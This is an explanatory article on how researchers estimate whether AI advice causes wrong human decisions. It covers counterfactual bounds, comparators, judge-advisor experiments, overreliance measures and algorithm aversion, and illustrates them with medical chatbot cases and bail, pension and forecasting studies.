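# How much AI advice contributes to human decisions that go wrong

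## What it means for advice to cause a wrong decision

People ask AI systems for advice on decisions they then make themselves, such as whether to see a doctor about a symptom or how to invest a pension. This is already common in health. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure that about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT every week. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of the advice that chatbots give patients, cites a survey by KFF, an American health-policy organisation, in which 41% of people who get health information from AI said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

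When someone makes a bad decision after receiving AI advice, the advice may have caused the mistake, or they may have been about to make it anyway. Both cases look the same to an observer. Telling them apart is a problem in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what would have happened under different circumstances. The central concept here is the counterfactual decision, which is what the same person would have decided in the same situation under a stated alternative, such as having no AI advice.

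### A man with double vision

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who had episodes of double vision in the days after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. He contacted the specialist who had done the procedure, who called the symptoms harmless after-effects and told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency room if they came back.

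The symptoms came back. The man was already considering a stroke, but he hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip, so he asked ChatGPT whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure. The reply was yes, with advice to inform his physician and a note that such disturbances are usually temporary and improve on their own. He was relieved and stayed at home. About 24 hours later, he had a third episode and called an ambulance. The hospital diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a short interruption of the brain's blood supply that can precede a full stroke. He went home two days later with no lasting deficit.

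The case report's title names ChatGPT as the cause of the delay. Nobody disputes that the man decided after reading the advice, and his decision agreed with at least the part of it that he took to heart. But the causal claim is that he stayed at home because of the advice, which depends on what he would have done that day without a chatbot, and nobody observed that. He suspected a stroke and a doctor had told him to go in, so he might have gone. He was also looking for a reason not to go, and the specialist had already given him one, so he might have stayed at home anyway.

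Agreement with advice is easy to mistake for influence. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether arrested people must post cash bail. A scoring formula produced a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it only in a randomly chosen part of them. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge saw it and in 69.9% of the cases where the judge did not.

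Asking people directly does not solve the problem. In a Saudi survey of health consumers, *Assessing the Use, Impact, and Perspectives of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 22.3% reported that they had postponed a visit to a physician because an AI tool reassured them, and 25.3% that they had sought care because a tool recommended it. People can report what they read and what they did next, but they can only guess, perhaps correctly, what they would have done without the chatbot.

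### Four kinds of person

Statisticians describe the problem using potential outcomes, the results one case would have under each possible treatment. Each person has a decision they would make with the advice and one they would make without it, which Ben-Michael and colleagues call D(1) and D(0). Only one of the two can ever be observed, so if the person gets the advice, D(0) stays unknown. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, calls this obstacle by its standard name, the fundamental problem of causal inference.

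Let W(1) be 1 if the decision with advice is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let W(0) be defined the same way for the decision without advice. Four combinations of W(1) and W(0) are possible.

| Kind of person | Without advice, W(0) | With advice, W(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Right either way | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong either way | 1 | 1 |
| Misled | 0 | 1 |
| Rescued | 1 | 0 |

Advice causes a wrong decision only in the misled. When someone has taken advice and decided wrongly, we know only that W(1) = 1, which is true of both the misled and the people who would be wrong either way. The man with double vision could belong to either group.

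The scheme is a little crude when there are more than two options. Suppose a person has a medical complaint that she should treat at home. Without advice she would have booked a doctor's appointment, and with it she calls an ambulance. She counts as wrong either way, although the advice made her mistake bigger.

A probable example of a rescue comes from Japan. *Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction* (Ikeda, Oyamada and Hayashi, 2026) describes a man in his early sixties with chest discomfort, toothache and a cold sweat, who thought the cause might be his teeth or ordinary fatigue. He typed his symptoms into a chatbot, which told him to contact emergency services immediately and gave the same answer when he asked again. He had his family call eleven minutes after the symptoms began. He was having a heart attack, and doctors reopened the artery in time to limit the damage.

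Like the Swiss story, this one doesn't show what the man would have done without the chatbot, though that is easier to overlook here because the chatbot was right and the story ends well. He was worried enough to measure his pulse and blood pressure and to ask three times. Without the chatbot, he might have called an hour later, or not at all.

### A thousand people, sixty more mistakes

A single case doesn't show what the person would have decided without the advice, so researchers study groups. For example, among 1,000 people with the same symptom, 200 might decide wrongly if none of them had advice, and 260 if all of them did. A large randomised experiment can estimate both numbers because random assignment makes the people with and without advice alike on average.

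The net rise is 60, and the obvious reading is that the advice misled 60 people. In fact 60 is only the minimum. Write *m* for the number misled, *r* for the number rescued and *b* for the number wrong either way. The people who err without advice are those who are wrong either way plus those whom advice would rescue:

*b* + *r* = 200

The people who err with advice are those who are wrong either way plus the misled:

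*b* + *m* = 260

Subtracting one line from the other gives *m* − *r* = 60. The experiment determines this difference but not *r* itself. The rescued all come from the 200 who would otherwise err, so *r* can be anything from 0 to 200, and *m* anything from 60 to 260.

| Rescued | Wrong either way | Misled | Right either way | Errors without advice | Errors with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 60 | 740 | 200 | 260 |
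| 100 | 100 | 160 | 640 | 200 | 260 |
| 200 | 0 | 260 | 540 | 200 | 260 |

Every row produces the same data, but the chatbot in the top row does a modest amount of harm and no good, while the one in the bottom row changes whether 460 people decide correctly. It prevents errors by all 200 people who would have made them and causes 260 others to err. With the second chatbot, it would be well worth finding out who those 260 are.

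Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, give a starker version in which 10% of patients die in both the group that takes a drug and the group that takes a placebo. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. The difference would matter to a patient, though perhaps not to a health ministry.

In general, if people err at rate *p*₀ without advice and *p*₁ with it, the share misled is at least *p*₁ − *p*₀ (or zero, if that is negative). It is at most the smaller of *p*₁ and 1 − *p*₀, because a misled person must be wrong with the advice and right without it. Kallus proved that these limits are the tightest possible. If the data record only who got the advice and who erred, every value in the range fits them, however many people take part.

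Knowing more about the people helps narrow the range. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 have a confusing form of the symptom, and that 160 of them err without advice and 120 with it. Only 40 of this group would have been right unaided, so the advice can have misled at most 40. Of the other 800, 40 err without advice and 140 with it, so between 100 and 140 are misled. The total errors are still 200 without advice and 260 with it, but the number misled now lies between 100 and 180. By Kallus's theorem, the range narrows to a single number only if, in every such group, everyone has the same outcome with the advice or everyone has the same outcome without it. A question that no one gets wrong unaided would meet this condition, since the advice would have no errors to prevent.

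In practice, too, a small net change can result from larger changes that mostly cancel out. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, had 299 people judge how urgently a described patient needed care, showed them ChatGPT's answer, and asked again. Accuracy went from 54.8% to 54.2%, a net loss of about two people. But of the 36 participants who were right at first and then saw wrong advice, 14 gave up their right answer. At least a dozen others must have switched from wrong to right for the net loss to be only two. This design comes close to observing the same person's decisions with and without advice, but some people change their minds on a second look anyway, and no group got a second look without advice.

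All of this concerns how many people the advice misled. Whether it misled a particular person is a separate question. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) addresses it using the probability of necessity, which is the chance that someone who decided badly after advice would not have done so without it.

### Compared with what?

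We measure the effect of advice against an alternative, called the comparator. So far the comparator has been no advice at all, which is often unrealistic. A worried man without a chatbot will usually phone somebody or type his symptoms into a search engine.

Whether ChatGPT contributed to the delay in the Swiss case depends on what its reply is compared with. Compared with no advice, it misled the man if his own suspicion and his doctor's instruction would have sent him to hospital. Correct advice is a more demanding standard. When Saenger and colleagues later asked ChatGPT outright whether the disturbance could be a stroke, it replied that it could and urged the reader not to delay care. The man would probably have gone to hospital if he had read that reply. By this standard, the reply he did get contributed to the delay even if he would have stayed at home with no advice, because it lacked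 a warning that would probably have changed his decision. Part of the contrast is due to the man's own wording, though, since the reworded question was a better one. The reply can also be compared with another chatbot's. When the doctors tried his original question on Google's Bard, it too called the problem usually temporary, but it told the reader to see a doctor right away to rule out anything serious. A man hoping to stay at home could have read that as reassurance or as a reason to go.

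To judge whether AI advice caused a wrong decision, most people first think of comparing it with a web search. That comparison is now blurred because many search engines show AI-written overviews as standard, so someone who avoids chatbots and uses a search engine may still be getting AI advice. A model writes these overviews from snippets of the search results and can repeat errors in them. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes an experiment on health questions in which some participants got a plain page of ten links and others got a similar page with an AI-written overview on top.

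Of the 1,000 people, 260 err with the chatbot and 200 with no advice. Suppose that 260 would also err with a search engine, because it repeats the chatbot's error, and that 120 would err with correct advice. Then the chatbot adds 60 errors compared with no advice, 140 compared with correct advice, and none compared with the search engine. These figures are consistent because each compares the chatbot with a different alternative. The zero means that moving everyone from the chatbot to the search engine would leave the total number of errors unchanged, not that the chatbot is harmless, and the 260 who err after searching might not be the same 260 people.

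The right comparator depends on the question. A person deciding whether to use a chatbot should compare it with whatever they would use instead. Correct advice is the better comparator for judging whether the developer should have built something better. A claim that AI advice caused a certain number of mistakes is incomplete without a stated comparator.

Experiments have built-in comparisons that are easy to overlook. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) asked people how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to charity. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody, so the study can compare AI advice with both human advice and no advice. Neither kind of advice changed what people did with the money. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues gave AI advice to all 400 participants,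 South Korean employees dividing a hypothetical pension balance among investment products. Half saw an aggressive portfolio and half a cautious one, and about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations showed up in the final choices, so it matters a good deal which advice people get. Because everyone received advice, this comparison cannot show whether either portfolio led to better or worse choices than no advice.

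### Offered, read and followed

How often bad advice leads to a bad decision varies. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested the health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on varying versions of 60 clinician-written cases. In 52% of the emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. When family or friends in the description played the symptoms down, recommendations in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. These results about the advice are worrying, but they do not show how many people would wrongly stay at home because of it, because a patient still has to open the tool, read the reply and act on it, and some would have stayed at home regardless.

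Trials in everyday settings usually control only who is offered advice. Chen and colleagues randomly gave some patients at a large public hospital in China access to a chatbot before their appointment. Only 17% of those patients used it. Compared with patients of the same doctors who had no access, the patients with access were 4.6 percentage points less likely to leave with a prescription, against a baseline of 87%. This is an intention-to-treat effect, which means it averages the effect of the offer over everyone who received it, whether or not they used the chatbot.

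An offer that a patient ignores presumably doesn't change the visit. If so, the whole 4.6-point drop came from the 17% who used the chatbot, and the drop among them was 4.6 / 0.17, or about 27 points. Statisticians call this the complier effect, the effect of using the advice among people who use it only because somebody offered it. This calculation is valid as long as the offer has no effect by itself and doesn't discourage anyone from using the advice. If some people would use the same advice without an offer, the divisor is the increase in use that the offer produced.

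Suppose that only 250 of the 1,000 people in the example had opened the chatbot. The 60 extra errors would then raise the error rate by 6 percentage points among everyone offered advice, and by 24 points among those who used it. A hospital deciding whether to offer a chatbot needs the smaller figure, since many of its patients will also ignore the chatbot. The larger figure is more relevant to someone who used the chatbot and then decided badly, but it is still an average, and it describes people who used the chatbot only because it was offered. The man with double vision went to ChatGPT unprompted, and people like him may react to advice quite differently.

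The effect of following advice is even harder to study, because researchers can choose who is offered advice but not who believes it. Many people who follow a recommendation were already leaning that way, so comparing followers with everyone else again confuses agreement with influence. People can also follow advice only in part. In the pension experiment, the 81% of participants who revised their portfolio after seeing the recommendation made, on average, about half of the suggested adjustment.

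### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

Chen and colleagues measured changes in decisions and were careful not to call them mistakes. Some of the missing prescriptions may have been for unnecessary drugs, and others for appropriate care. Calling a decision wrong requires a standard to judge it by, and the outcome is a poor standard.

The Swiss patient made a bad decision that turned out all right. A good decision can also turn out badly. Suppose one in 10,000 people with a certain kind of headache has something dangerous, and good medical practice is to wait a day. If all 10,000 wait, they have all decided well, even though one of them comes to harm, and advice to wait did not mislead that person. A decision is bad if it was a poor choice given what the person knew, or could easily have found out, at the time, whatever the outcome.

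Advice affects the decision, D(1) or D(0), and the decision affects the outcome, which Ben-Michael and colleagues write as Y(*d*), the result that would follow from decision *d*. Advice causes harm through a decision only if D(1) differs from D(0) and the two decisions lead to different results. In the Swiss case, the first condition is plausibly met. The second is doubtful for lasting injury, since the man recovered fully despite the delay, though he spent a day at a risk that treatment might have lowered. A claim for injury needs both conditions. One such claim is the suit a former pastor filed in July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

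Researchers still often judge decisions by their outcomes, because outcomes are what they can record. In the Wisconsin trial, a release counts as a mistake if the released person would go on to miss court or commit a crime. By that standard, a judge who releases someone with a 5% risk of doing so has made a mistake if that person then does. Over hundreds of randomised cases, such bad luck affects both groups about equally, but in a single case it can make a sound decision look like a mistake. Sometimes there is no standard for calling a decision wrong. The aggressive pension advice raised both the expected return and the risk of people's portfolios, with no detectable change in the return per unit of risk. It clearly changed what people chose, but nobody can say whether it misled them without knowing how much risk each person should bear.

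### Advice and the choice not to decide

The four kinds of person all reach some decision with or without advice, but often someone who answers wrongly with advice would have given no answer without it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With AI available, almost nobody declined, whether participants had to request the advice or saw it automatically. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors led them to say "I don't know" more often, but still far less often than people without AI.

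A person who would have declined to answer without advice, but answers wrongly after reading it, is misled under the definition above, because she is wrong with the advice and not wrong without it. A study that scores only the answers people give can miss such cases. Suppose that without advice, 500 of 1,000 people decline, 400 answer correctly and 100 answer wrongly. With advice, all 1,000 answer, 750 correctly and 250 wrongly. The share of answers that are wrong rises only from 20% to 25%, but the number of people who give a wrong answer rises from 100 to 250.

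## Measuring how far people move toward advice

In the triage experiment by Kopka and colleagues, people gave an answer, saw ChatGPT's, and answered again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor experiment, in which the judge makes the decision and the advisor, a person or a system, gives the advice. The name goes back to a 1995 paper by Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley. Researchers who study AI advice still mostly use this design. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI at the right times, and in 20 of them people gave a first answer before seeing the advice.

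In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events. They then saw each question again, with their own estimate and one from another student, and gave a final estimate. In the sample question, about the opening of the Suez Canal, the first estimate is 1905 and the advice is 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so both are far off, but their average misses by less than two years.

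The students were about as accurate as their advisors, so they should have given both estimates roughly equal weight. On average they moved only 27% of the way to the advice, but their average error still fell from 56 years to 45. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had already found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. In most such experiments, people move about a third of the way or a little less. *Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006) reviewed the early research. A later review of 143 studies, *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues), found that laboratory experiments and observational research inside organisations had become separate literatures. The measures below come from the laboratory experiments.

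### Weight of advice

The standard measure for numerical answers is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves in the final estimate:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a woman thinks a second-hand bicycle is worth £100. A chatbot tells her £160, and she settles on £120. She has moved £20 out of a possible £60, so the weight of advice is 0.33. If the bicycle is really worth £90, her error has grown from £10 to £30, but if it is worth £130, her error has shrunk from £30 to £10. The weight is the same in both cases because the formula does not include the true value.

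The true value matters for the size of the error. If *w* is the weight of advice and overestimates count as positive, then

final error = (1 − *w*) × first error + *w* × error in the advice

For a bicycle worth £90, this gives ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 70 = 30. When one estimate is too high and the other too low, as with the Suez Canal, the errors partly cancel, so even mediocre advice often helps.

A bigger error does not always lead to a wrong decision. If the seller of the £90 bicycle wants £110, the woman now buys it, though she would have refused before the chatbot's advice, so the chatbot has misled her. If the seller wants £130, she refuses with or without the advice.

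In another experiment, Yaniv had a computer make up advice by adding years to people's first estimates or subtracting them, so that half of the advice pointed away from the truth. Any move towards that half made the estimate worse. People gave this harmful advice an average weight of between 0.18 and 0.34, depending on how much they knew and how far the advice was from their first estimate. They gave advice that pointed towards the truth a weight of between 0.27 and 0.42, so they could tell the difference a little, but not nearly well enough to ignore the harmful half.

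### What the average leaves out

When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero. A chatbot that confirms the woman's £100 may make her much surer of it, but the weight of advice can't measure that change. When the advice is close to the first estimate, small movements can produce large weights. If the chatbot had said £101 and she had settled on £105, the weight would be 5.

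Researchers usually cap values above 1 at 1. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) set the cap at 5 instead. Their participants answered on a slider running from certainty in one option to certainty in the other, and someone who agrees with the advice can reasonably end up closer to certainty than the advice was.

People also sometimes move away from advice, which gives a negative weight. Recording negative weights as zero biases the average upwards. Suppose the advice has no effect, but half of people happen to move a tenth of the distance towards it and half move a tenth of the distance away. The true average weight is zero, but setting the negative weights to zero raises it to 0.05. This hardly mattered in Yaniv's first experiment, because over 95% of final estimates lay between the first estimate and the advice.

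A more serious problem when counting mistakes is that very different behaviour can produce the same average weight. Suppose 300 people value the £90 bicycle at £100 and are then advised that it is worth £160. If they all move to £120, the average weight is 0.33. It is also 0.33 if 100 people move to £160 and the other 200 stay at £100.

| Seller's price | Misled if everyone moves a third of the way | Misled if a third adopt the advice fully |
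|---|---|---|
| £110 | 300 | 100 |
| £130 | 0 | 100 |

How far people move toward advice varies from answer to answer. In Yaniv's first experiment, the weight on advice was about 0.3 or less in 58% of answers and about 0.7 or more in 22%. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that only 34% to 54.5% of answers changed after advice, depending on the task. They suggest that people first decide whether to use the advice and then how far to move.

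Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, analysed over 100,000 answers from 49 judge-advisor studies by whether people declined the advice, adopted it or compromised. Compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare, but results varied a great deal, and in some studies more people declined than compromised. An average weight of a third is therefore a poor guide to how many decisions the advice changed.

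### Yes-or-no decisions

Many decisions have no halfway point, and the simplest measure for these is the agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the advice. But it also counts decisions that would have been the same without the advice, as the Wisconsin bail trial showed. The switch fraction avoids this problem because it is the share of people who switched to the advice among those whose first answer differed from it.

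Switching to the AI's answer can be a mistake or a correction, so in 2023 Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) gives the formulas. Relative AI reliance is the share of people who switch to the right answer, among those who were wrong at first and then saw correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share who keep their right answer, among those who were right at first and then saw wrong advice.

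Suppose 1,000 people each make one yes-or-no decision, and the advice is right for 800 of them.

| First answer | Advice | People | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 560 | 560 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 120 | 120 |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 84 | 56 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Relative AI reliance is 120/240, or 50%, and relative self-reliance is 84/140, or 60%. The other 56 of those 140 people (40%) started out right and ended up wrong. If people's first answers are what they would have decided without advice, the advice misled exactly these 56 people. One minus relative self-reliance is therefore the share of people misled, among those who would have been right without advice and saw wrong advice. By the same reasoning, the advice rescued 120 people. In the triage experiment, relative self-reliance was 22/36, or 61%, so the advice misled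 39%.

The two older measures cannot provide this. In the table, the agreement fraction is 79.6% and the switch fraction is 176 out of 380, or 46%. Both would be the same if all 176 people had switched to correct advice.

Overreliance means following AI advice when it is wrong. Many studies measure it as the share of people shown wrong advice whose final answer matches it. In the table that is 116 out of 200, or 58%, but 60 of those 116 had given the same wrong answer before they saw any advice. Casolin and colleagues object that without a first answer, nobody can separate reliance on the AI from a mistake that would have happened anyway. Raees and Papangelis list a different formula, which counts only the people who went from right to wrong and divides by everyone who at first disagreed with the AI. That gives 56 out of 380, or 15%. Anyone comparing overreliance rates from different papers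 has to check what each one divided by.

### Is the first answer what the person would have done?

The figure of 56 depends on two assumptions. One is that the person's first answer matches the decision they would have made without advice. The other is that their final answer matches the decision they would have made if they had read the advice without being asked for an answer first.

People who know that advice is coming may not try hard at first. They then make more early mistakes than they would on their own, and some people the advice misled look as if they would have been wrong without it. Yaniv guarded against this by mentioning the second round only after the first was over. Vodrahalli and colleagues paid people for accuracy both before and after the advice. Requiring a first answer also distorts the results, because someone who would have said "I don't know" has to guess. If she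 guesses wrong and then follows wrong advice, she too looks as if she would have been wrong without it, although the advice misled her.

Stating an answer may also make people cling to it. Yaniv doubted that commitment explained his results, since his students answered privately, earned money for accuracy and did not have to justify their answers. He thought people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* tested both this explanation and the idea that people overrate their own judgement, and found neither adequate. It also reports that people often ignored advice when revising their own estimate, but averaged when combining other people's estimates. Yaniv et al. (2012) also argue that prior opinions lead people to give others' opinions too little weight.

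Whatever the reason, people seem to follow advice less when they already have an answer of their own. Judge-advisor experiments may therefore understate how often wrong advice misleads people who read it before forming a view. It is unclear how much this matters outside the laboratory, because many people already have a view when they open a chatbot, as did the man with double vision, who suspected a stroke.

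Asking people for a first answer can also make them think harder about the problem, which designers of AI tools sometimes want. Raees and Papangelis list "cognitive forcing", design features that make people think before they accept advice, among the methods that have improved reliance on AI. One such feature is asking for an answer before showing the advice. The usual way of measuring overreliance may therefore also reduce it.

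Other features of the design push people towards changing their answers. When experimenters repeat a question alongside advice and ask for a final answer, they hint that a revision would be welcome. Researchers can correct for this, and for changes of mind that would have happened anyway, by including a group that sees the question again without advice.

Suppose that 10% of people who start out right go wrong after a second look without advice, compared with 40% of the 140 people in the table who saw wrong advice. By the limits given earlier for two groups, the advice misled 30% to 40% of the 140 relative to a second look alone, which is still a fairly narrow range of 42 to 56 people.

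### Separate groups

Researchers can instead skip the first answer and randomly assign people to get advice straight away or no advice. Nobody then has an earlier answer to defend or gets a hint to revise it, but the estimate of how many people were misled is less precise. If people shown wrong advice behaved as they do in the table, 58% of them would err, against 30% of similar people without advice. The advice would then have misled between 28% and 58% of them, or 56 to 116 people out of 200. The before-and-after design gives 56 for the same behaviour, but it is more precise only because it treats each person's first answer as the decision they would have made without advice.

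One way to test that assumption is to randomise when the advice appears. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues did this in an online experiment in which people judged whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation together with the question, while others answered before seeing it and then revised their answers. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experimenters found no clear differences in accuracy or the rates of false alarms and missed cases.

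This is mildly reassuring for the judge-advisor design. But two groups can make the same number of errors even if the advice both misleads and corrects more people in one group than in the other. Guo and colleagues also found that the best score people could have achieved differed between the two groups, and they think the conclusion should be re-examined.

An experiment could combine the designs by giving one group no advice, one group advice immediately, one group advice after a first answer, and one group a chance to revise a first answer without advice. Comparing the first two groups would measure the overall effect of the advice, and comparing the other two would help identify whose decisions changed. The experiment would need many participants, but it would test the first-answer assumption using the same task and advice.

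### Following too often, or at the wrong times

The 1,000 people in the table made 764 correct decisions. The AI alone would have made 800, so people apparently followed it too little. Yet 56 of their mistakes came from following its advice when their own first answer was right. Guo and colleagues noticed that people in real studies often seem to rely on AI too little overall, but lose accuracy mostly by accepting wrong advice. They resolve this contradiction by separating how often people follow the advice from how well they choose when to follow it.

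Their method compares people with an ideal chooser who sees the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the case itself, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. Suppose for simplicity that this chooser always picks correctly when the two answers differ. It then gets all 380 of those cases right, plus the 560 in which both answers were right, for a total of 940. The baseline is the better of two simple rules, always following the AI (800 right) or always keeping the first answer (700). The most that combining the answers could gain is therefore 940 − 800 = 140.

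If the ideal chooser followed the AI as often as the people did, in 176 of the 380 disagreements, it would do so only when the AI was right. In the other 204 it would keep the first answer, which was right 140 times. Its total would be 560 + 176 + 140 = 876 correct answers.

| | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Ideal chooser | 940 |
| Ideal chooser who follows the AI as often as people did | 876 |
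| Better simple rule: always follow the AI | 800 |
| What people did | 764 |

The drop from 940 to 876 is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too much or too little. Here people followed it in 46% of disagreements, below the ideal of 63%. The drop from 876 to 764 is the discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the possible gain of 140, which gives 0.46 and 0.80. The two add up to more than 1 because people did worse than the simple rule.

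A person could reach 940 only if something on the screen revealed every error. Guo and colleagues define the ideal by the information that people actually have. In many experiments each case is unique, so they can estimate only upper and lower limits on what an ideal chooser would achieve.

They applied the method to an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with AI help. Explanations of the AI's answers had failed to improve performance, and the experimenters suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from poor choices about which questions to follow it on. A general warning to trust the AI less would probably have helped little, because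 people would also have rejected some correct answers.

Another reanalysis covered an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, in which the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by using their answers as well as the AI's. An experiment like this can show that people should have followed the AI more, but it is a poor test of whether they can combine its judgement with their own.

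Both losses compare people's decisions with ideal use of the same advice, rather than with decisions made without advice. The people in the table made 176 fewer correct decisions than the ideal chooser, but 64 more than in their own first answers. A large discrimination loss is therefore not evidence that people would have been better off without the AI.

### When the advice is a conversation

These measures all need a first answer, one identifiable piece of advice, and a final answer in the same form as the first. A conversation with a chatbot may include none of these. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chatbot asked to choose between two options may argue for both, or recommend one with varying confidence. A user might accept its main argument but reject its recommendation, and neither the switch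 fraction nor the weight of advice can describe that.

In a chat, the person also helps to produce the advice. Researchers running a standard judge-advisor experiment can fix the advice beforehand, but two people who bring the same problem to a chatbot may ask different questions, get different replies and follow up differently. By the tenth message, it may be hard to separate what the person thought from what the chatbot suggested. Many personal decisions also have no agreed right answer, so researchers can't use relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance to study them either.

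Ibrahim and colleagues propose several replacements. Researchers could track a person's views from message to message, measure how much of the chatbot's text appears in what the person writes, or record whether people check its sources. They also suggest judging reliance by its results, so that overreliance would mean relying on the chatbot without achieving the desired outcome.

Some of these measures would reveal more about how people use chatbots, but they don't show what the chatbot caused. Overlap between a chatbot's text and a person's has the same weakness as the agreement fraction, since the person might have written something similar without the chatbot. A person who relies on a chatbot and fails might also have failed without it.

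Comparing randomly chosen groups, as the experiment on charitable giving did, still works because it needs only the final decisions. The whole conversation counts as the advice, however long it is, so the comparison cannot show which message made the difference.

Researchers can ask people for a decision before the first message and again after the last, but asking beforehand may change the conversation. If someone had first asked the man with double vision to write down whether he should go to hospital, he might have put that question to ChatGPT and received the more urgent kind of reply that his doctors later got.

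## Whether people prefer advice from algorithms or from humans

People usually know, or think they know, whether advice came from a human or a machine. Algorithm aversion is giving less weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a human, and algorithm appreciation is giving it more. Each term comes from the title of a well-known paper, and the two papers seem at first to contradict each other.

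### After seeing the algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) describes five experiments on whether people would rather bet on a statistical model or a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people acted as university admissions officers. They forecast how former business students had ranked among their classmates, using details such as test scores and essay quality. A model made forecasts from the same details.

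Most participants began with 15 practice rounds, in which they saw each student's true rank beside their own forecast, the model's forecast, or both. The rest had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students. In *An example data analysis*, Collins counts these choices from the experiment's data.

| Forecasts people had seen in practice | Chose the model |
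|---|---|
| None | 59 of 91 (65%) |
| Only their own | 57 of 90 (63%) |
| Only the model's | 23 of 90 (26%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) |

Rejecting the model cost people money, since its forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw practice forecasts from both the model and a human saw the model do better, yet they chose it less often than people who had never seen it forecast. Seeing their own mistakes, which were larger, did not put people off their own forecasts in the same way.

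Part of the reason may be that people expect too much of a model. In another of the experiments, people ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 ranks exactly right, but it got 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves and would have got 2. Practice roughly halved both expectations but significantly reduced people's confidence only in the model. They also thought humans were better than models at learning from mistakes, which might make a model's mistake look permanent.

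Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti have since suggested another explanation. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, they argue that people choose human forecasters because human forecasts vary more, and people accept a greater risk of a very bad forecast for a better chance of a very good one. This fits the 2015 data poorly, since participants in those experiments thought the model was more likely than a human to be exactly right.

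### The same number with two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had 202 people guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them all the same advice, 163 pounds, and asked for a second guess. The man weighed 164 pounds. The advice was the average guess of earlier participants, so the researchers could truthfully describe it either as other people's estimate or as the output of an algorithm.

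People who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for people who thought it came from other participants. Algorithmic advice also got more weight when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and when they guessed how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and her co-authors asked 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list for the study of judgement, to predict the attraction result, and on average they expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

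People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a human's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some people that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm that averaged 314 people's estimates. Ideally, people should have moved their own estimates halfway towards the single person's and all the way to the algorithm's. They moved 24% of the way to the person's and 34% of the way to the algorithm's, so they fell much further short with the algorithm.

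When 70 American national security professionals made forecasts about world events and business, they gave little weight to advice from either algorithms or humans. When the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm, their final forecasts were less accurate than those of members of the public, who had listened to it.

### How both findings can be true

The most important difference is whether people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Logg's participants and the first group in the table above had not, and 65% of that first group chose the model over their own judgment. The two papers therefore agree about people who are new to an algorithm.

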